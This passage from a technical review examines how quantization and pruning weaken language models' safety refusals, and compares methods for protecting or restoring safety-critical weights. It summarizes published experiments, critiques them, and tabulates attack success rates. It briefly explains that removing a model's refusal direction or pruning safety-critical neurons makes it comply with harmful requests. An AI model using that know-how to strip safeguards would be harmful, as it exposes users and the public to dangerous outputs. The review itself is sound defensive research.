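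In their test without retraining, Chen and colleagues probably kept 60% of the weights in 16-bit. That would reduce Llama-2-7B-Chat from 12.6 GB to about 8.8 GB, not counting the storage needed to record the positions of the exempt weights. The 3.5 GB they list for a 4-bit Q-resafe model is for the retrained version, which has no exempt weights. Their size column is also doubtful, because it gives the same 3.5 GB for Gemma-7B-Instruct, which takes 17.1 GB in 16-bit and so needs about 4.3 GB at 4 bits per weight.

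### Protecting 60%, 40% and 20%

Al Hakim and colleagues varied the share of weights protected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared their own selection with weights chosen by SNIP. The table shows the attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, and the accuracy on SafetyBench, which they ran only with their own selection.

| Share in 16-bit | SafetyBench | Do-Not-Answer, own score | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, own score | HEx-PHI, SNIP |
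| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (original) | 76.5% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 75.7% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| 0% (plain AWQ) | 75.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

With the paper's own score, the attack success rate barely changes as the share of protected weights falls from 60% to 20%. But these tests can't show that 20% is enough, because AWQ alone hadn't raised Llama's attack success rate on either set of prompts. To find the smallest sufficient share, a test has to start from a compressed model that refuses clearly less often than the original.

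On SafetyBench, the model answered about 240 fewer of the 11,434 questions correctly with only 20% of the weights protected than under plain AWQ. A drop of 2 points on so many questions is unlikely to be chance, and it appeared at all three settings of β, the penalty for general importance (accuracy was 74.0%, 73.8% and 73.7%). Al Hakim and colleagues nevertheless call performance "relatively stable" as the protected share falls.

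Restoring a fifth of the weights to their original values shouldn't normally make a model worse than restoring none. The errors in those weights may have been cancelling errors in others, or the software may have quantized the remaining 80% differently from plain AWQ. The results may also contain a copying error. At 20%, the fairness scores for β = 0.5 and β = 1.5 are identical to three decimal places on all four measures, even though the SafetyBench scores for the same two builds differ.

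Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that their selection outperforms SNIP, especially when few weights stay in 16-bit, but the evidence on refusal is mixed. On the 939 Do-Not-Answer prompts, the SNIP builds gave fewer harmful replies than theirs at every share of weights kept in 16-bit (36 against 40, 38 against 48, and 32 against 45). On the 300 HEx-PHI prompts, the SNIP builds gave more (25 against 22, 24 against 21, and 28 against 20). Most of these differences are small enough to be chance.

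Their claim is better supported for fairness. On Jigsaw, which tests whether a model judges the toxicity of comments equally well for different social groups, their selection scored 0.743 at 20% and SNIP 0.730, against 0.739 for the original. But only their ranking includes a fairness score, so an advantage on fairness is expected. The comparison doesn't show that subtracting general importance, the main difference between the two safety scores, improves refusal.

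Even 20% is a large share by the standards of earlier work. In AWQ's experiments with ordinary text, protecting 1% of channels or fewer was enough, and Wei and colleagues broke refusal by deleting about 3% of the weights. Protecting 20% covers nearly seven times as many weights as that region, so it is a poor test of whether the region would be worth protecting by itself.

### Spending the same memory on more bits

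An engineer with memory to spare could give every weight an extra bit instead of leaving some in 16-bit. A fair test should therefore compare the protected build with a uniformly quantized build of the same size, as well as with plain 4-bit.

Each additional bit roughly halves the step between allowed values, and so halves the typical rounding error. In the scheme used in the earlier examples, the largest weight in a group is divided by 7 at 4 bits, 15 at 5 bits, 31 at 6 bits and 127 at 8 bits. The table gives the share of weights that an engineer could exempt for the same memory:

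| Bits for every weight | Rounding error left, compared with 4-bit | Exempt share, before positions | Exempt share, one-bit map | Exempt share, SpQR-style list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 47% | 8.3% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 23% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 6% | 33.3% | 25% | 12.5% |

With SpQR's list, exempting 3.1% of the weights takes as much memory as raising every weight from 4 bits to 5. If lost refusals grow in proportion to the rounding error, as Kaya's experiments suggest they roughly do, the fifth bit would prevent about 53% of them. Exemption would be the better use of memory only if that 3.1% of the weights caused more than 53% of the lost refusals. For exemption to compete with 8-bit quantization, a quarter of the weights would have to cause about 94% of them.

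These thresholds are a little too strict, because exempting a large weight can shrink the quantization step for its neighbours. It is also possible to meet them. Dettmers and colleagues found matrices in which 1% of the weights caused over 75% of the error on ordinary text, and exempting 1% adds only 0.32 bits per weight, including the list of exempt weights. It is still unknown whether losses of refusal are ever that concentrated.

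Al Hakim and colleagues didn't set out to compare builds of equal size, but they did test two 8-bit methods on the same models and prompts. FP8 stores weights and activations as 8-bit floating-point numbers. The other method, from *LLM.int8()* (2022), stores them as 8-bit integers but handles the few input channels with unusually large activations in 16-bit. It therefore includes a small exemption of its own, chosen by activation size and not by refusal data. The changes from the original models, in percentage points, were:

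| Model and build | Do-Not-Answer, ASR | HEx-PHI, ASR | SafetyBench | English, safe | Korean, safe | Arabic, safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, FP8 | +2.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemma, LLM.int8() | +2.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama, FP8 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama, LLM.int8() | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −3.6 |
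| Qwen, FP8 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| Qwen, LLM.int8() | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Most of the changes are under 1 point and only one is above 3. These builds need about 8 bits per weight, while those with 60% of the weights protected need at least 11.2. In most of these tests, 8-bit quantization kept the original's behaviour at least as well, and it used less memory. The closest match in size is Llama with 20% protected, at 7.4 bits with a one-bit map. It had lower attack success rates than either 8-bit build but scored about 2 points lower on SafetyBench, and it was further from the original on all three measures.

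Eight bits don't guarantee this. SmoothQuant, another 8-bit method, reduced Gemma to producing irrelevant text. On Do-Not-Answer, FP8 and LLM.int8() raised Gemma's rate of harmful replies almost as much as 4-bit AWQ did (2.6 points), despite much finer rounding. Protecting 60% of the weights limited the rise to 1.1 points, the one clear case where exemption did better than 8-bit quantization. But finer rounding made so little difference that something else about the quantized runs may have caused the rise.

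Chen and colleagues found much more damage from 8-bit quantization. In their sampling test, AWQ raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate by an average of 10.0 points at 8 bits and 11.8 points at 4 bits. For Gemma, the increases were 6.0 and 6.2 points. They also report a rate of 19.2% for Llama under LLM.int8(), in a separate test where the original model's rate was probably 0.3%.

An 8-bit build has about one eighteenth of the rounding error of a 4-bit build, so rounding should do far less damage at 8 bits. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed the rate of harmful replies by at most 1.2 points. The near-equal damage at 4 and 8 bits in Chen and colleagues' test suggests that their AWQ builds differed from the originals in some other way, such as the software or the prompt format. If the protected builds didn't share that difference, the exempt weights may explain little of their good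 results. That possibility weakens what had looked like the best evidence for exemption.

### Repairs that add no 16-bit weights

Several methods are meant to restore refusal while leaving every quantized weight in low precision. In the main form of Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues generate answers to each prompt with both the original and the quantized model. They then train the quantized model to prefer the original's answer, using direct preference optimization, a standard way to learn from pairs of better and worse replies. They change only the weights with the highest SNIP scores and round those changes to the same low-bit format as the rest of the model.

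They varied the share of weights that the training could change in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Share of weights updated | ASR | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 0% | 42.2% | – |

All the weights in these models are stored in 4 bits, so the table doesn't show how many weights to exempt. Updating 20% of them gave about 70% of the improvement from updating all of them, but keeping the same 20% in 16-bit could do much less. This is because exempting a weight only preserves its original value, while training can move it anywhere on the quantization grid to compensate for errors elsewhere.

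Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, criticise Q-resafe for relying on mixed precision and so giving up some of the efficiency of quantization. That is a fair description of the version with exempt weights but not of the retrained one. Their own method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, changes how the rounding errors fall. Before quantizing a layer, it multiplies the weight matrix by an adjustable matrix T and the inputs by the inverse of T:

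WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

Without rounding, the output would be the same for any T. With rounding, some choices of T do less damage than others. AWQ's scaling is a simple case, in which T only stretches individual channels. Most methods of this kind choose T so that the quantized output stays close to the original. Wee and colleagues use this loss instead:

loss = D(aligned, quantized) − α · D(pretrained, quantized)

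D measures how far the quantized model's next-token probabilities are from those of a reference model. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the original chat model, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained model, the version before safety training. If the pretrained model would answer a harmful request with "Sure" and the chat model with "Sorry", both terms penalise a quantized model that starts to favour "Sure". The first term covers the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the two reference models. The calibration text comes from Wikipedia and contains no refusal data.

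Wee and colleagues quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harder than quantizing weights alone. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% on SafetyBench. Its accuracy fell to 57.5% with OSTQuant, the method they built on, but only to 60.1% with the new loss function, which recovered about half of the drop. (Al Hakim and colleagues report 76.5% for the original on the same benchmark, so the two studies must have run it differently.) The gains over OSTQuant were smaller on Llama-2-7B, from 48.9% to 49.7%, and on Qwen2-7B, from 66.5% to 66.8%.

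The Llama-3.1 gain depends on α = 0.75, which gave 60.1% accuracy, compared with 58.1% at α = 0.5 and 59.0% at α = 1. If Wee and colleagues chose α by its score on SafetyBench, the 60.1% is probably slightly too high. SafetyBench doesn't measure refusal, but they report that on Qwen2-7B the method also had the lowest attack success rate on AdvBench. The procedure took about 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant. The finished model runs no slower, because the software folds T into the weights.

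A related method, *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the quantizer's scaling and clipping settings. It first trains a simple classifier on each layer of a safety-trained model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations. It then chooses settings that keep the activations for harmless requests close to their original values while pushing those for harmful requests towards the harmful side of the classifier. With 8-bit weights and activations, fine-tuned Llama-2 models gave harmful replies 7.6% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% without the method. Repairing a model with 7 billion weights took under 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The damage came from fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, so the result doesn't show how well the method repairs refusals lost to 4-bit rounding.

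### Speed

Neither Al Hakim and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report the speed or size of their builds with exempt weights, although both present their methods as efficient. Generation speed for one user depends mostly on how much data the chip reads, so the storage figures limit the possible speedup. Plain 4-bit storage allows a speedup of at most 4 times over 16-bit weights, and 8-bit allows 2 times. With 60% of the weights exempt and a one-bit map, the limit is 16 / 12.2, or about 1.3 times. With 20% exempt it is about 2.2 times, and with 1% in SpQR's list it is 3.7 times.

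Real speedups are smaller because GPUs process scattered weights inefficiently. A GPU does most of its matrix arithmetic in special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers in one format. Scattered exempt weights don't form such blocks, so the chip must process them in slower general-purpose units and look up the position of each one. *MixLLM* (2024) cites measurements in which multiplication by a scattered matrix used less than 10% of the hardware's capacity, whereas ordinary multiplication usually uses over 60%. The slowdown matters most when a server answers many users at once, because arithmetic rather than memory then limits the speed. With a one-bit map, if some weights take 4 bits and others 16, the chip also can't find a given weight without first counting the exempt weights before it.

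SpQR avoids that problem by keeping the low-bit matrix complete and handling the exempt weights separately. Dettmers and colleagues sort the list of exempt weights by row and then by column, and divide the matrix into equal-sized blocks. Each group of GPU threads copies a large slice of the list into fast on-chip memory, picks out the exempt weights in its block, and multiplies them by the matching inputs. Sorting helps because exempt weights often share a row, so the chip can read neighbouring entries together.

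On an A100 with a 1,024-token prompt, the 16-bit version of LLaMA-7B produced 46 tokens per second. SpQR produced 27 with PyTorch's standard sparse-matrix routine and 55 with the custom routine. The custom routine thus made SpQR 20% faster than the 16-bit model, at less than a third of the size and with under 1% of the weights exempt. Dettmers and colleagues expect a further gain from merging the two multiplications into one step, but they say this would be very difficult to implement.

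The slowdown also grows with the number of exempt weights. *Fast and Efficient 2-bit LLM Inference on GPU* (2023) reports that exempting even a few weights adds a fixed delay, because the chip has to start an extra routine. With more exempt weights, the delay rises in proportion to their share. The paper therefore recommends exempting no more than about 0.5%, taken only from certain groups. LLM-MQ, a method described in the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), also keeps 0.5% of the weights in 16-bit. Shares of 20% or 60% are far above what these methods were designed for.

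Hardware can process exempt weights more easily when they fill whole channels. LLM.int8() gathers the exempt channels into a small 16-bit matrix, multiplies it as usual and adds the product to that of the 8-bit matrix. In models with up to 13 billion weights, it needed at most seven exempt channels per matrix, which added about 0.1% to memory use. Storing the positions also takes negligible memory, since one index covers thousands of weights. *MixLLM* similarly varies precision only between whole output features.

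Protecting a whole channel uses memory on many weights that don't need protection. Dettmers and colleagues compared exempting individual weights, whole rows and whole columns on LLaMA-65B. For the same memory, exempting individual weights improved text prediction much more than exempting rows or columns, even counting the memory needed to list the exempt weights. There is no such comparison for refusal.

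Another option is to protect whole attention heads. When Dettmers and colleagues mapped which weights in LLaMA-65B were most sensitive to rounding on ordinary text, some heads stood out as regular stripes 128 weights wide. But sensitivity varied a good deal within those heads, and the stripes didn't appear in the value matrices or the MLPs, where Qi and colleagues found many of the safety-critical weights in dense models. Protecting whole heads could therefore miss many of the weights that matter for refusal.

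Whole layers are the simplest unit to protect, because each matrix then has a single format and ordinary software can run it. In a model with 8 billion weights spread evenly over 32 layers, keeping one layer in 16-bit adds about 0.38 GB to the 4-bit version. This is worthwhile only if a few layers account for most of the damage, and whether they do seems to depend on the model.

The best evidence on this comes from the key-value cache, the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps to avoid processing them again. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights in 16-bit, quantized the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits, and counted how many of the original model's refusals turned into compliance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, quantizing the first layer's cache alone reversed 68.8% of refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, the worst layer reversed 23.5%, but 33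 of the 48 layers each reversed more than 10%. Exempting one layer would therefore be a sensible first attempt for Qwen but not for Yi.

In some of the models tested, a few channels with very large values set the rounding step for the others, and the channels that mattered for refusal lost most of their detail. Giving each small group of channels its own step restored many of the refusals without any 16-bit exemption. The same could happen with weights, as the earlier example with the weight 1.40 suggests. Reducing the group size from 128 weights to 32 adds only about 0.38 bits per weight if each group has one 16-bit scale, which is close to what exempting 1% of the weights with SpQR's list adds.

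LLM-MQ chooses layers more systematically. It uses gradients to estimate how much quantizing each layer to 2, 3 or 4 bits would raise the model's loss, then finds the combination with the smallest total increase that fits a fixed memory budget. An engineer could compute the same estimates on refusal data and add 8 and 16 bits to the options. Because the size would be known from the start, the engineer could compare the result directly with a model of the same size that uses one bit width throughout.

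## Can safety-critical weights be kept out of the pruning mask?

An engineer can protect chosen weights from pruning in two main ways. One is to compute the pruning score on refusal data, and the other is to prune first and then restore some of the deleted weights. Both reduced harmful replies in small tests on models that had lost half their weights, but neither consistently restored refusal to its original level. Neither test compared the chosen weights with an equal number of randomly chosen ones. Protecting weights is also harder in pruning than in quantization, because pruning destroys more of each weight than rounding does, and protecting one weight usually means deleting another.

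### What an exemption costs at fixed sparsity

At a fixed sparsity (the share of weights to delete), protecting one weight means deleting another, and the harm from this depends on how freely the software can select the other weight.

Suppose a second block of four weights sits beside the four example weights in the same row. On ordinary text, Wanda scores the first block 0.03, 1.1, 0.42 and 1.40, and the second 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Half of the eight must go. By the SNIP scores computed earlier, the weights 0.42 and 0.03 matter most to refusal, so these are the ones to protect. The table adds up the Wanda scores of the deleted weights, as a rough measure of the damage to ordinary text:

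| Exempt weights | Any four of the eight deleted | 2:4 pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.42 and 0.03 | 0.50 | 2.65 |

When any four weights can be kept, protecting 0.42 and 0.03 removes only a minor weight from the second block, because Wanda would have kept 0.42 anyway. Under 2:4, a protected weight has to replace another in the same block, so protecting 0.42 removes −0.11 from the first block, and protecting 0.03 as well removes 1.40.

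The benefit to refusal shrinks as well. Without exemptions, the 2:4 mask deletes weights from the first block with SNIP scores totalling 0.36. Protecting the weight 0.42 lowers that total to 0.26, but protecting the weight 0.03 as well lowers it only to 0.25, because the mask must then delete the weight 1.40, which also matters to refusal. At fixed sparsity, an exemption gains only the difference between the score of the weight it saves and the score of the weight deleted in its place.

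An engineer can avoid some of this by deleting slightly fewer weights, or by using a looser pattern such as 4:8, which removes four of every eight weights. In the example, 4:8 gives the same results as choosing the weights freely, but the hardware support described earlier is for 2:4.

### What pruning does to refusal

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) includes tests of five ordinary chat models before and after pruning. SparseGPT, the second method in the table, adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. The figures are attack success rates in percent, as scored by a judge model:

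| Model | Unpruned | Wanda 20% | Wanda 50% | Wanda 2:4 | SparseGPT 50% | SparseGPT 2:4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 29.0 | 17.3 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 14.3 | 18.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 17.0 |

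Removing 20% of the weights made almost no difference. Removing half with Wanda raised the average rate from 12.3% to 19.4%, and removing half in the 2:4 pattern raised it to 31.2%. Both remove the same number of weights, so restricting the pruning to the 2:4 pattern added more harm (11.8 points) than the unrestricted pruning did (7.1 points).

Wanda 2:4 pruning damaged general ability as well as refusal, cutting Llama's average on five general benchmarks from 67.3 to 22.1. Severe damage can also hide a loss of refusal. Deleting the smallest half of the weights (magnitude pruning) lowered the attack success rates of Qwen and Llama, but both models then scored zero on school mathematics problems.

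Light pruning looks worse by a different measure. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted harmful requests that the original model refused and the compressed one answered. Across six models, these lost refusals averaged 7.3% after magnitude pruning at 20%, compared with 5.7% after 4-bit quantization and 3.2% after 8-bit. This count includes the ordinary churn that Kaya described. In Llama-3.1-8B, pruning changed the decision on 11% of prompts, and lost refusals made up only 4%. Pruning still compares poorly, since 4-bit storage saves far more memory than deleting a fifth of the weights.

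The largest drops in refusal rate come from removing whole layers. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* covers four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights that lost between an eighth and a quarter of their layers. The original models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, and the pruned versions refused 29% to 51%. The test looked for refusal phrases and didn't check whether the other replies were harmful. Some of those replies were probably useless, because the pruned models had lost almost all ability to do mathematics or call software tools.

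Retraining restored those refusals without exempting any weights from pruning. After retraining on a million tokens, about a sixth of them from safety examples, all four models regained at least 96% of their original safety score, which is the average of how often a model refuses unsafe prompts and how often it answers benign ones. Qwen also went back to refusing many benign prompts (59%).

Pruning half the weights saves less memory than plain 8-bit quantization, because the surviving 16-bit weights and the record of their positions take about 9 bits per original weight. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, recommend quantization over pruning after testing ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, though they didn't measure refusal. Qwen2.5-7B's robustness score fell from 67.1% to 56.5% under Wanda 2:4 but was about 68% in both 4-bit versions.

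### Computing the pruning score on refusal data

The simplest form of protection changes only the text that the pruning software reads. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used Wanda to delete half the weights of two Llama chat models. They did this once with scores from AdvBench requests and refusals, and once with scores from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, after filtering out anything related to safety. They then tested the models on 100 other AdvBench requests and counted replies without a refusal phrase. All figures are percentages:

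| Model and version | Plain requests | Adversarial suffix | Varied sampling, chat format | Varied sampling, no chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 16 | 9 | 0.6 | 27 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal data | 17 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary data | 17 | 24 | 2.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, magnitude | 60 | 35 | 1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal data | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 |
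| Llama-3-8B, ordinary data | 4 | 13 | 11.2 | 12 |

(The plain requests also lacked the chat format, which probably explains why the original Llama-2 failed to refuse 16 of them.)

Refusal data did better than ordinary data in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The models pruned with it stayed within 4 points of the originals on every test. Many of the differences are only a few replies, but they are consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the easiest case for the method, because the requests used for scoring and testing came from the same collection.

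Using refusal data instead of ordinary data reduced general ability only slightly. On five ordinary tasks, Llama-2 averaged 59.5% with refusal data and 61.2% with ordinary data, while Llama-3 averaged 61.4% and 61.7%, respectively. The two masks probably shared most of their weights, because refusals are also English prose and Wanda separates kinds of text only coarsely.

This method doesn't strictly exempt safety-critical weights, because it doesn't guarantee that any particular weight will survive pruning. Its score also doesn't account for ordinary text, and an engineer would probably prefer one that covers both safety and ordinary text.

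*Debias-SparseGPT*, by Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), shows how to build one, although its target is social bias and not refusal. SparseGPT scores a weight w in column j of a matrix as

w² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where H = XXᵀ summarises the inputs X that the layer receives. The new version uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, with inputs X₀ and X₁, and adds a term for the difference between them:

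H = X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ + 2(X₀ − X₁)(X₀ − X₁)ᵀ

The method now penalizes deleting a weight more heavily if the deletion changes how differently the layer responds to the two sentences. With a quarter of its weights removed, Qwen-2.5-7B correctly declined to guess on 74.4% of questions designed to invite stereotypes, compared with 70.6% under plain SparseGPT and 73.2% before pruning. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.1% before pruning to 60.5%. Preserving the original model's behaviour couldn't have produced a gain that large, so the method evidently changes behaviour as well as protecting it. Pairs of harmful and harmless requests could replace the stereotype pairs, but Proskurina and colleagues didn't try that.

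Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, come closer to a true exemption by reserving places in the mask. Their software chooses a new mask for each batch of prompts. It first runs a small sample of the activations through a few layers. If these resemble stored activations from harmful prompts more than those from benign ones, it reserves places for the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels. It fills the remaining places by the usual score. The total number of channels kept stays fixed, so each reserved channel may displace another.

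With 30% of channels removed, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of test prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, when it had the reserved places. It refused 38% without them and 32% with random pruning. The accuracy of its decisions on harmful and harmless prompts together also rose from 62% (57.5% in the paper's text) to 74%, so the extra refusals weren't indiscriminate. But the method reduces only computation, not memory use, because every weight has to stay in memory in case the next batch needs it.

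### The refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili also examined the compressed models' activations to find out why refusals were lost. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the activations. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

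Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they examined. Quantization with AWQ or LLM.int8() barely changed that direction, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular). In the pruned models, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. They conclude that this larger shift explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does.

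Their own results fit that explanation poorly. The models pruned with refusal data were safer, even though their directions were less similar to the original than those of the models pruned with ordinary data (0.35 against 0.54 in Llama-2, and 0.73 against 0.90 in Llama-3). The similarities are also hard to compare, because the search picks the best layer and token position separately for each model, and for most pruned models it picked a different layer or position from the original's. The one pruned model in which both matched had the highest similarity, 0.90. Two directions from different layers or positions in the same unpruned model might differ just as much as the directions compared here. If Kadadekar's AWQ results are right, a stable direction also doesn't guarantee refusal.

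The repair that Chhabra and Khalili propose strengthens the original direction r in one layer of the pruned model. It changes the two matrices that write the layer's results, one in attention and one in the MLP:

W_new = W + α · r rᵀ W

This multiplies the part of the output along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves the rest unchanged. In the Llama-2 model pruned with refusal data, harmful replies to plain requests fell by 41%, from 17 to about 10 in 100. In the model pruned with ordinary data, the suffix attack's success rate also fell by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. In magnitude-pruned Llama-2, the rate of harmful replies to plain requests fell only from 60% to 48%. Some of the Llama-3 results must be misprinted, because a rate of one reply in 100 can't fall by 18.4%.

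Accuracy on general tasks changed by at most 2 points. Chhabra and Khalili didn't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, which matters because the method works by amplifying refusal. The repair also fills in the zeros of both matrices, which in Llama-2-7B brings back about 31 million nonzero weights, or 0.5% of the model.

### Pruning first and restoring weights afterwards

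Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, restore far fewer weights. Their method starts from a pruned model and the original, and works in three steps:

1. It shrinks one attention head at a time almost to zero in the original model and measures how much the activations on harmful requests change. The heads that cause the largest changes count as safety-critical.
2. Within those heads, it scores each weight (which the paper calls a neuron) once on refusals and once on harmless data, using Wanda, SparseGPT or SNIP.
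3. It restores a deleted weight if the weight ranks in the top q% for refusal and only narrowly missed being kept for general use.

In symbols, the restored set is

(S_safe(q) ∩ S_general(p_max)) − S_general(p)

where p is the percentage of weights that pruning kept. With p = 50, p_max = 70 and q = 35, a weight returns if it is in the top 35% for refusal and ranks between 50% and 70% on harmless data. Wei and colleagues excluded weights that matter to general ability, whereas this rule requires restored weights to have some general use.

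The main tests used six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Li, Yi and colleagues removed half the weights of the language part with Wanda and sent each model 968 harmful requests with images. The success rates average two test sets:

| Model | Original | Pruned | After restoration | Share of loss recovered | Restored, per million deleted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
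| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% | 38.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% | 180 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% | 6.5 |

In Qwen2-VL, restoring fewer than two of every million deleted weights (thousands in total) cut harmful replies from 215 to 162. In LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3, harmful replies fell only from 169 to 162, which could easily be chance.

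The full recovery reported for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the best of several settings that Li, Yi and colleagues tried on the same test requests. With q at 50 instead of 35, the model recovered 54% of the loss.

The restored weights may not be specific to refusal either. When Wanda removed 60% of Qwen2-VL's weights, restoration lowered the attack success rate only from 27.1% to 25.6% but raised the average score on two general benchmarks from 48.2 to 63.4. In that model, the method seems to have found weights that matter for general performance. Restoring randomly chosen deleted weights from the same heads would have been a useful comparison. Li, Yi and colleagues instead restored entire heads in two models, which produced one or two more harmful replies in 500 than the selective method. That difference is too small to support their inference that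 some weights harm safety.

The choice of pruning method mattered much more than restoring weights. Qwen2.5-VL's rate was 3.1% after SparseGPT without restored weights and 11.0% after Wanda with restored weights, while the general scores were within 1.5 points of each other. SparseGPT's advantage doesn't carry over reliably to other models, since the two methods were nearly level at 50% in the earlier table of text-only models.

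Evidence on text-only models is thin. Pruning with Wanda raised the number of harmful replies to 100 AdvBench requests from 0 to 6 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B. Restoring some of the deleted weights lowered these counts to 4 and 19, and accuracy on a reading test fell by about a point in each model. The paper's table shows that fewer than two of every million deleted weights were restored, but the accompanying text implies about ten times as many.

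Restoring pruned weights avoids the fixed-sparsity problem because it deletes no others in exchange, and the sparsity hardly changes. The method recovered about a fifth of the lost safety in both Qwen vision models pruned to the 2:4 pattern, but a block that gets a weight back has three nonzero weights and no longer fits the format. The software would have to store the restored weights in a separate list, as SpQR does, or delete others from the same blocks.

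Retraining could make refusal less dependent on a few weights. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually remove safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning while training the model to refuse without them. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a similar method that switches off selected activations during training, so that only the rest of the network can learn to refuse. Both methods are meant to protect against someone who deliberately prunes the safety-critical neurons. A model trained this way might also withstand ordinary pruning better, but that would need to be tested separately.

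### Pruning and quantization together

Engineers can combine pruning with quantization. A 2:4 model with 4-bit weights takes about 3 bits per original weight, including two bits to record the position of each weight kept. There seems to be no published test of exempting safety-critical weights in such a model. Each exempted weight would need protection from both deletion and rounding, which call for different scores. Pruning can also change which weights refusal depends on, so scores from the original model may be out of date when the quantizer runs.

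The closest experiment aims to remove weights that promote unsafe answers, rather than protect weights that matter for safety. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each weight's Wanda score on unsafe answers with its score on safe ones, then uses the comparison to delete about 3% of the weights. In Mistral-7B, the share of unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%. In an 8-bit version, unsafe replies fell from 20.7% to 3.8%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.0% to 41.0%.

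When Si and colleagues deleted the 3% in a single pass, spread evenly over the model, its score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 2.70. When they deleted it in small rounds, recomputing the refusal scores and choosing where to cut next after each round, the usefulness score stayed at 7.13. The two versions differ in more than timing, but the gap is a reason to recompute refusal scores during pruning, and again before quantization, instead of relying on one list from the original model.

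Mixture-of-experts models are another gap, because pruning them can remove whole experts. *RAZOR* (2026) introduces one such method and warns that a pruned model's agreement with the original on safety-related inputs doesn't establish that alignment has survived. Protecting an expert would keep millions of weights, including many unrelated to refusal.

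## Does protection hold on other prompts, in other languages and under attack?

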